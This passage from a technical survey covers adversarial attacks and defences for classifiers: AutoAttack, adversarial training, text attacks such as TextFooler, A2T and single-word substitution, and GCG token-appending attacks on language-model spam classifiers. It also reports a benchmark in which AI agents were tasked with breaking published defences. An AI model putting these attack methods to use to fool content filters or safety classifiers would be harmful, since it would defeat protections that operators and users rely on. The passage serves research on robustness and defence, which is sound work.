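Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to run without adjustment. It consists of four attacks run in sequence, and the RobustBench leaderboards use it. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. They start with large steps and, at set points, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision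 boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The two versions of PGD use different losses, because the usual one fails when a network's scores are very large. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another:

loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

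where z_y is the score of the correct class. If the top three scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a network can't hide its gradient by inflating its scores. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims for each of nine wrong classes in turn.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack.

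A fixed test can't cover every defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Developers may also tune a defence, deliberately or not, until it passes the standard test. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict the kinds of model on their leaderboard and invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack displays a warning that its result may be too high.

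*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack's usual perturbation budget is unrealistically large. At 8/255 per pixel, even simple detectors catch almost all of its images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, so this result resembles the 2017 test in which the attacker didn't know about the detector. Several methods passed that test and were then defeated by an attacker who did know.

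### Can AI agents break defences?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Two of them later helped test whether AI agents could carry out such attacks. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for image defences with public code, and got 51 implementations from 46 papers running. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy drops below half its normal level.

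In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these results:

| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The remaining 63% of real defences are not necessarily robust. In the earlier version, the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got only 31 of the 51 implementations running in a suitable form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. These are coding problems, and coding agents have improved much since mid-2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

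The scores may also be slightly too high because researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the models may have seen them in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help it. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

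### Weighing the record

The 32 defences are not a random sample, so their 94% failure rate can't be generalized to all defences. The 2018 study is the least selective because it covered every eligible paper at one conference, but it left out two defences with proofs. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs by hand and included only one of any group that they expected to fail in the same way. Defences appear to do better in Croce and Hein's larger collection, where most models lost less than ten points under AutoAttack, but a fixed set of attacks is a weaker test than attacks adapted to each defence.

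Most of the attacks also assumed complete knowledge of the model, which few real attackers have, but attacks can work without it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of a classifier with the extra "adversarial" class, using different training images, and 98% of the examples they made for the copy also fooled the original. Hiding the details may help more with other defences, such as the 2018 one that rebuilds parts of an image. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the rebuilding works.

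Attack code can also contain mistakes. One of the six defences that Athalye and colleagues reported as completely broken switches off units at random and averages the network's answers over many runs. Their implementation left out the averaging. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, corrected this and found that the original attack no longer worked, producing the chosen wrong label less than half of the time even after 10,000 steps. Examples made for the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that the defence was masking gradients. Dhillon and Carlini then took the gradient from the undefended network while testing each image on the defended one, and the defended network's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

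The defence was still broken, but for two years the published evidence for this was invalid. The error was found only because both teams had released their code. Seven of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 came without code, so they had to rebuild them and could have made similar mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues had the original code for all thirteen defences they tested, which makes their 2020 results easier to trust.

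## How do adversarial training and data augmentation work?

In adversarial training, developers train the classifier on adversarial examples and keep generating new ones against its current version. This method held up better against adaptive attacks than any other defence in the three re-testing studies. Szegedy and colleagues tried it in 2013, but the standard form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

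### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss:

minimise over θ: E[L(θ, x, y)]

E is the average over inputs x with true labels y, and L is the classifier's loss. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The inner maximisation attacks the classifier, and the outer minimisation trains it to withstand the attack. The label y stays the same because the objective assumes that no permitted change alters the true label.

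If developers could compute the inner maximum exactly, a low value would guarantee robustness on that input. For a two-class filter with the usual logarithmic loss, a worst-case loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the filter labels the input correctly under every permitted change. But developers estimate the maximum with PGD, which may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, and RobustBench lists a network trained by their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

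### One training step

1. Take a small batch of training inputs.
2. Attack the current model. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and took seven PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, then discard the altered inputs.

The two-feature classifier described earlier shows what this does. Ordinary training gives feature A a weight of 1 and the more accurate but fragile feature B a weight of 300. A typical malicious input has A = 1 and B = 0.03, so it scores 1 + 300 × 0.03 = 10.

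An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 moves A to 0.94 and B to −0.03, its usual value for legitimate inputs. The score falls to −8.06, and the input passes as legitimate. Because A is still positive and B is now negative, the update raises the score of this altered input by increasing A's weight and reducing B's. Training on the original input would have increased both weights.

Over many steps, B's weight shrinks towards zero. If the weight became negative, the attack would push B up to 0.09 instead, and the next update would raise the weight again.

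Step 4 treats the altered inputs as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition fully holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

### How data augmentation differs

Data augmentation also trains on altered inputs, but the alterations don't depend on the current model. A developer might flip photographs, add random noise or reuse stored adversarial examples. The table compares four ways of training the two-feature classifier, assuming the features vary independently and follow bell curves. The random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the stored examples all fooled the original classifier.

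| Training inputs | Weight of B (A = 1) | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 300 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Randomly shifted copies | 30 | 97% | 51% |
| Stored adversarial examples only | −319 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Fresh adversarial examples | 0 | 84% | 83% |

Random shifts make B less reliable, which lowers its weight, but not enough. The classifier learns from the stored examples that a negative B means "malicious", which is wrong for every ordinary input. Adding the originals back would fix the problem in this small example, because B would average about zero in both classes. But a real network has many other fragile features, and a new attack can use ones that the stored examples did not cover, just as the spammer found new harmless words.

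Random changes are even less useful when there are many features. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues point out that almost all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so less than a trillionth of the region of permitted changes is more than 1% of the way in from the surface. A random change is therefore nearly always about as large as the budget allows, but its direction is harmless. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was much higher at the points PGD reached than at random points.

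Tests of image augmentation have given contradictory results. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues list five papers on MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels. Three found that it improved robustness, one found no effect and one found that it did harm. They also tested five newer methods, which improved robustness only when combined with classical changes like flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone.

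Developers can combine the two techniques by adding new images to the training set and then generating a new attack on every image at each training step. This combination gives the best results on CIFAR-10.

### When one attack step is not enough

Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a single FGSM step takes much less computation. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way had no robustness against PGD. With small budgets, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and works reasonably well.

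FGSM usually takes a single step to the edge of the permitted range. If an attacker can raise a pixel by up to 8 units, the network can learn to keep the loss low at +8 while leaving a peak at +4. FGSM would miss the peak, while PGD with steps of 2 would find it. The training would then have masked the gradient without removing the adversarial example.

This can happen suddenly, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls catastrophic overfitting. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network's accuracy under PGD collapsed around the thirteenth pass through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. A developer who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have thought the training was going well. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) links this kind of collapse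 to a sudden increase in the loss's non-linearity, which makes FGSM ineffective.

*Fast is better than free* found that a random starting point and a moderate step size make FGSM training work. With a budget of 8/255, steps larger than 11/255 left the network with 0% robust accuracy. Developers can also run PGD on a batch of training images from time to time and stop training when accuracy drops. Some changes only delay the collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that it happened after about 30 passes through the training data with plain FGSM and after about 180 with a faster variant. Other remedies penalise a loss that is far from linear or add adversarial examples made for other models.

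Single-step training can come close to the original multi-step results. RobustBench lists the network from *Fast is better than free* at 43.21% robust accuracy, less than one percentage point below the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' multi-step method, although the two networks have different designs.

### Results on images

Mądry and colleagues got their best results on MNIST, where their network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training worked on them.

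The table follows progress on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using the lowest robust accuracy known to RobustBench in April 2026.

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original method (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With extra photographs and a larger network (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
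| With 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million generated images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The result in the last row was the best on the leaderboard. Another entry modified the same network and reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack using BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered pictures, but its network was not on the April leaderboard.

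CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is much harder, and the best robust accuracy listed for it was 42.66%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raised the record robust accuracy from 59.6% to 71.0% against attacks with a budget of 4/255 per pixel, by training a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 71.54% on ImageNet.

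### More data, real and generated

Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but stalls or falls on new ones. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) lists early stopping among the remedies. For example, a developer can set aside 1,024 training images and keep the version of the network that is most robust on them.

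More training images also help, and developers can produce them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues found that classifiers become more robust when the training images come from newer diffusion models with better image quality. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench trained without extra or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy, about 16 points below the record.

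Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data while keeping the rest of the training the same. Trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images, their network had 77.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.9% under PGD. Trained on 90% generated images, it had 94.4% and 73.8%. They didn't use early stopping, which may have lowered the accuracy of the network trained on only the original images.

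Part of the gain may come from generated images that closely resemble the benchmark's test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large generated datasets contain such images, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on a small share of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give about the same robust accuracy as training on all of them. Gains on images unlike the training data may therefore be smaller than those on the leaderboard.

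### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 to measure how robustness depends on scale. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain with both unlimited. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.

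The formula suggested that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, while the earlier network, with 267 million parameters, reached 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train the network that holds the RobustBench record.

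They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their best network needed more than 10²¹ calculations, so this forecast extends far beyond their data. Better training methods could also change it.

To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. An invalid image is not an adversarial example, because its true label has changed or disappeared. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class.

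If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small and the judges were not independent, but it suggests that the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is large enough to change some true labels.

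### What adversarial training costs

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole. They reduce the computation by training first on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In one comparison, using a three-step attack in the first stage doubled the computation but left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5%. Even with the shorter method, their largest network took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder.

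Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Images | Budget | Average accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (Euclidean length) | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 7.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 17.5 |

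Only two of the robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The comparison is approximate, because Bunzel had to compare 94 of the 186 networks with a related design. Among the exact matches, the average losses were 4.0 to 14.0 points. In a spam filter, a loss like this would mean more blocked legitimate mail, more missed spam or both, depending on the threshold.

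The protection also weakens outside the budget used in training, and it can fail against larger changes or different kinds of change. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks exceeded that limit. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their largest ImageNet network only against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Its accuracy was 70.4% against attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the change, but only 46.7% against attacks that limited the sum of all pixel changes. These budgets are not equally strong, so the figures only roughly show how well the protection carries over. A spam filter trained against synonym swaps may similarly fail against paraphrases.

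### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In the two-feature example, the attacker can move B from a typical malicious value to a typical legitimate one, so a robust classifier has to ignore B and loses about 16 points of ordinary accuracy. More training data would not change this.

Very large budgets also force a trade-off. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier could resist that attack on one class only by giving grey that class's label, which would leave every picture of another class open to attack. A classifier whose answer never changed under this attack would have to give all pictures the same label, and would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

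Evidence from tuning is less clear. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the network's predictions. A number β sets the penalty's weight. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected from the trade-off. But robust accuracy did not rise in return, peaking at 71.3% when β was 3 and ending at 70.7% when β was 6.

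Larger networks and datasets improve both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is the main argument against an unavoidable trade-off between the two. Wang, Li and colleagues raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 73.0% to 83.3% and accuracy under PGD from 52.5% to 68.2% by scaling up. The best robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is now about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary network listed there. Much of the early loss of ordinary accuracy therefore came from using too little data and networks that were too small.

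Ordinary networks also improve with scale, so the loss in accuracy may remain. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison classified 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the ten most robust networks averaged 5.85 percentage points less.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, depending on how much useful evidence the attacker can fake. People recognise most of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the pictures still contain enough evidence for a better classifier to use. A malware detector may have less evidence left, and it may make more mistakes on ordinary files if it has to give little weight to signs that anyone can add, such as the /Linearized keyword.

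## Does adversarial training make text classifiers robust?

Adversarial training attacks the current classifier at every training step. An attack on an image takes a few gradient calculations, but an attack on a text can take far longer. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) say that generating one adversarial example can take tens of thousands of runs of the classifier. Some researchers avoid searching for real words by shifting the word embeddings slightly during training, as PGD shifts pixels. Others still search for real words but use less computation to do it.

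### Training on shifted word vectors

Training in vector space adds the worst small change δ to the embeddings, or vectors, e(x) of a text x:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, y)]

Takeru Miyato and colleagues were among the first to train text classifiers this way, and a later version, FreeLB, became common. The method doesn't require a list of synonyms or a sentence encoder. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) found that FreeLB took only 1.8 to 3.9 times as long as ordinary training.

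However, an attacker can only send words, not vectors. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with "good" at (0, 0), "decent" at (3, 0) and "bad" at (0, 2). If ε, the largest distance a vector can be moved in training, is 1, the region around "good" contains no other word, and the classifier may still fail when an attacker writes "decent". Raising ε to 3 would bring in "decent", but also "bad", so the classifier would learn to give "bad" the same label as "good". Some methods, including Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, avoid this by keeping the changes within the region spanned by a word's synonyms, but the defender then has to list the synonyms in advance.

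Some of the robustness carries over to real words, though estimates vary widely. Ivgi and Berant found that FreeLB raised BERT's robust accuracy on IMDB reviews from 41.2% to 62.5%. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of text defences, found much smaller gains on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% with no defence, 8.6% with FreeLB and 8.7% with PGD on the embeddings.

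### A2T: a cheaper search for real words

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), trains on real word substitutions:

1. Train the classifier normally for one pass through the data.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack the current classifier until the adversarial examples number 20% of the training set. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
3. Train for one pass on the original texts and the adversarial examples, keeping the original labels.
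4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 two more times.

The adversarial examples are therefore up to date with the model only at the start of each pass. Yoo and Qi got a more robust classifier with a 20% share of adversarial examples than with the higher shares they tried.

The attack, A2T, is a faster version of TextFooler. TextFooler runs the classifier 200 times to rank the words of a 200-word review, while A2T needs only one gradient calculation. It scores each word by adding up the absolute values of the gradient for that word's embedding. A2T also checks similarity with a sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory. Together these changes cut the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 5,988.

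Yoo and Qi then attacked the trained classifiers with A2T's own attack and four attacks they had not used in training. The table shows the attacks' success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
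| PWWS (synonyms from a dictionary) | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| SememePSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

Adversarial training helped most against the attack used in training. It also helped against the other attacks on long IMDB reviews, but much less on short ones. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have caused real errors, because TextFooler's usual rules let it change a text's meaning.

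Yoo and Qi also tested the adversarially trained classifier on old adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended BERT, but this static test made the defence look much stronger than it was. On IMDB, the classifier labelled 94.0% of the old TextFooler examples correctly, yet a fresh TextFooler attack still succeeded 66.0% of the time. On short film reviews, it labelled 57.6% of the old examples correctly, while the fresh attack succeeded 90.6% of the time.

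Unlike adversarial training on images, A2T did not noticeably reduce accuracy on unaltered text. It improved accuracy in six of eight comparisons, for example from 94.0% to 94.5% for BERT on IMDB. But a variant that took its replacement words from BERT lowered accuracy in all eight. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's suggestions often change the meaning, so that the classifier trains on wrong labels, as when "good" becomes "bad" but the label stays "positive".

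Ordinary data augmentation gave weaker protection than adversarial training. When Yoo and Qi augmented the training data with reviews machine-translated into German and back, the success rate of A2T's attack on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. A2T training reduced it to 12.7%.

### Examples made once or throughout training

Before 2021, researchers who trained on word substitutions usually attacked a trained classifier once, added the resulting examples to the training data and retrained. Ivgi and Berant compared this with generating new examples at every training step.

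Ivgi and Berant allowed synonyms for at most 10% of the words in a text. They also rejected any replacement that changed the part of speech or made the text much less probable under GPT-2, an early language model. Even so, an average IMDB review had about 10⁶⁴ permitted versions. TextFooler never undoes a replacement, so it can get stuck. Ivgi and Berant's attack, BFF, keeps a list of partly altered texts and continues from the one for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability, even if that is an earlier version.

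Robust accuracy was measured by attacking each trained classifier with both BFF and TextFooler, using a budget of 2,000 queries. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Training | Robust accuracy, IMDB | Robust accuracy, BoolQ | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8× |
| Eight random variants of each text | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
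| BFF examples, made once | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| BFF examples, made throughout | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

Training with fresh examples gave by far the most robust classifiers but took a very long time. Stored examples helped little for the time they took, because they reveal only the weaknesses of the old classifier they were generated against. On IMDB, random synonyms worked better than stored examples in less than a seventh of the time. Ivgi and Berant stress that FreeLB did far worse than training with fresh BFF examples, but on IMDB it beat the stored ones and took the least time of any defence in the table.

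The classifier that trained on fresh BFF examples also resisted a genetic attack it had not seen, with 81.9% accuracy on IMDB compared with 54.1% for the undefended classifier. But the genetic attack chose from the same synonyms, so this tested a new search method, not a new kind of change. People correctly judged the sentiment of 98% of the original IMDB reviews and 96% of those altered by BFF, so BFF mostly preserved the labels.

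### Training against single-word changes

Many successful attacks change only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), a team led from MIT, found that inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. They measured the power of a word w as

κ(w) = share of correctly labelled texts that w can flip when it replaces one word

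Testing every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 took 197 hours on one GPU for news articles and 115 hours for film reviews. On the reviews, 95% of all words could each change the classifier's label for at least 12.4% of the texts. These percentages count label changes whether or not the new text makes sense.

The attack tries the 50 most powerful words in every position, then picks the successful version that is most fluent and closest to the original. It fooled BERT on 82.7% of news articles and 93.5% of short film reviews. People judged that 87% of the altered articles and 93% of the altered reviews had kept their original label. Finding the powerful words requires the classifier's gradients, but an insider could compute the list once and leak it.

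To defend the classifier, Xu and colleagues retrained it on texts with one replaced word. In half of each batch, they used the current classifier's gradient to choose the most damaging replacement, much as HotFlip does. They call this data augmentation, but this half is a one-step form of adversarial training because its examples depend on the current classifier. The other half mixed original texts with random replacements and with words typical of other classes.

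The table shows how often the single-word attack succeeded against BERT after each kind of training.

| Texts | No defence | Random replacements | A2T | Single-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| Short film reviews | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |

The average fall was 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT, a smaller model. DistilBERT did not improve on short film reviews. MIT's news story, Chandler (2025), *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, reports a cut from 66% to 33.7%. The 66% is for a classifier already trained on random replacements, so the fall from an undefended classifier was larger.

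Xu and colleagues also tried TextFooler, BAE and a third attack that can change several words. After retraining, the attacks succeeded less often in 20 of 24 cases. But on new short film reviews, the share of word–review pairs in which the word could not flip the label rose only from 77.2% to 83.1%. Any one of at least 5,000 different words could therefore still flip the label of the average review, if one ignores meaning.

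### Transfer between kinds of attack

Besides swapping words, attackers can fool a text model by adding text, which spammers have long preferred. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of change protects against others. They studied models that score texts instead of labelling them, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. An attacker tries to raise an irrelevant passage's relevance score, much as a spammer tries to lower a message's spam score.

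They ran new attacks against each trained model. In the first three attacks in the table, the attacker edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first or 512 rounds had passed. The last column shows how often adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the passage's score.

| Reranker trained on | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Added sentence |
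|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Shifted word vectors | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Added text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training on added text almost eliminated that weakness but gave no protection against swaps. Training on typos or swaps did not help against added sentences. The combined training protected against the widest range of attacks without making the reranker's normal rankings worse, but an attacker who used a language model to suggest swaps still succeeded 92.4% of the time.

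These rates are high partly because the attack budget was large. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget can make a model look more robust than it is, so they also counted the edits an attack needed. The combined training raised the average from 62 to 151 edits against gradient-guided swaps. An attack therefore takes more work, which could matter to an attacker who has to query someone else's system.

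### Softer confidence as an alternative

The best defence in Wang and Lin's benchmark was a change to how the network's scores are turned into probabilities during training, rather than adversarial training. The scores are first divided by a number called the temperature, here 10. For example, scores of 5 and 0 normally give the first class a probability of 99.3%, but only 62.2% after the division. With this method, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 41.6%, compared with 6.6% without a defence. Training took only about 1.1 times as long as usual, whereas PGD on the embeddings took 6.3 times as long in a test with RoBERTa.

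Wang and Lin's own variant, which reached 43.3%, adjusts the temperature to the network's uncertainty. With two classes, their settings keep the temperature between 10 and about 10.35, so the two versions are nearly the same.

The evaluation ran attacks against each defended classifier, but used only TextFooler and TextBugger (which mixes word swaps with misspellings), both at their default settings. Neither attack is adapted to the defence. In the temperature method, the network trains on scores divided by a temperature, so it has to produce much larger scores to reach a low loss. If the operator leaves out the division after training, the probabilities can sit so close to 0 or 1 that changing a word hardly moves them, and the attack can't use them to find the words that matter. Vyas Raina and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2024, warned that extreme confidence can create an "illusion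 of robustness". An adaptive attacker would rescale the scores before using them, and the 43.3% might not hold against such an attack.

### Does more computation favour the defender?

Most of these results come from BERT and models of similar size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, including spam detection. Their main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a text, using gradients to choose them, as HotFlip does. This is a modern version of adding harmless words to spam, although the added tokens usually look like gibberish.

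Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. All the models classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so ordinary accuracy did not reflect the difference.

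Howe and colleagues trained classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and unaltered texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

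The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens at the end and does not use gradients. When an attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones lost much of it. No model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. A spammer can put the extra words anywhere, so a filter trained only on attacks that add them at the end is still vulnerable.

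Howe and colleagues then compared the computation needed for attack and defence on the spam task. At every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. If each doubling raised the attacker's computation by half, for example, then after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, while the attacker would need only about 58 times as much.

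Larger models shift this balance towards the defender, because attacking them takes more compute for a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. They extrapolate from one kind of attack, however, and the balance was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Their success rate also counts legitimate emails that the attack caused the classifier to label as spam, so it doesn't directly measure how much spam would get through.

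### Purifying the text's vector

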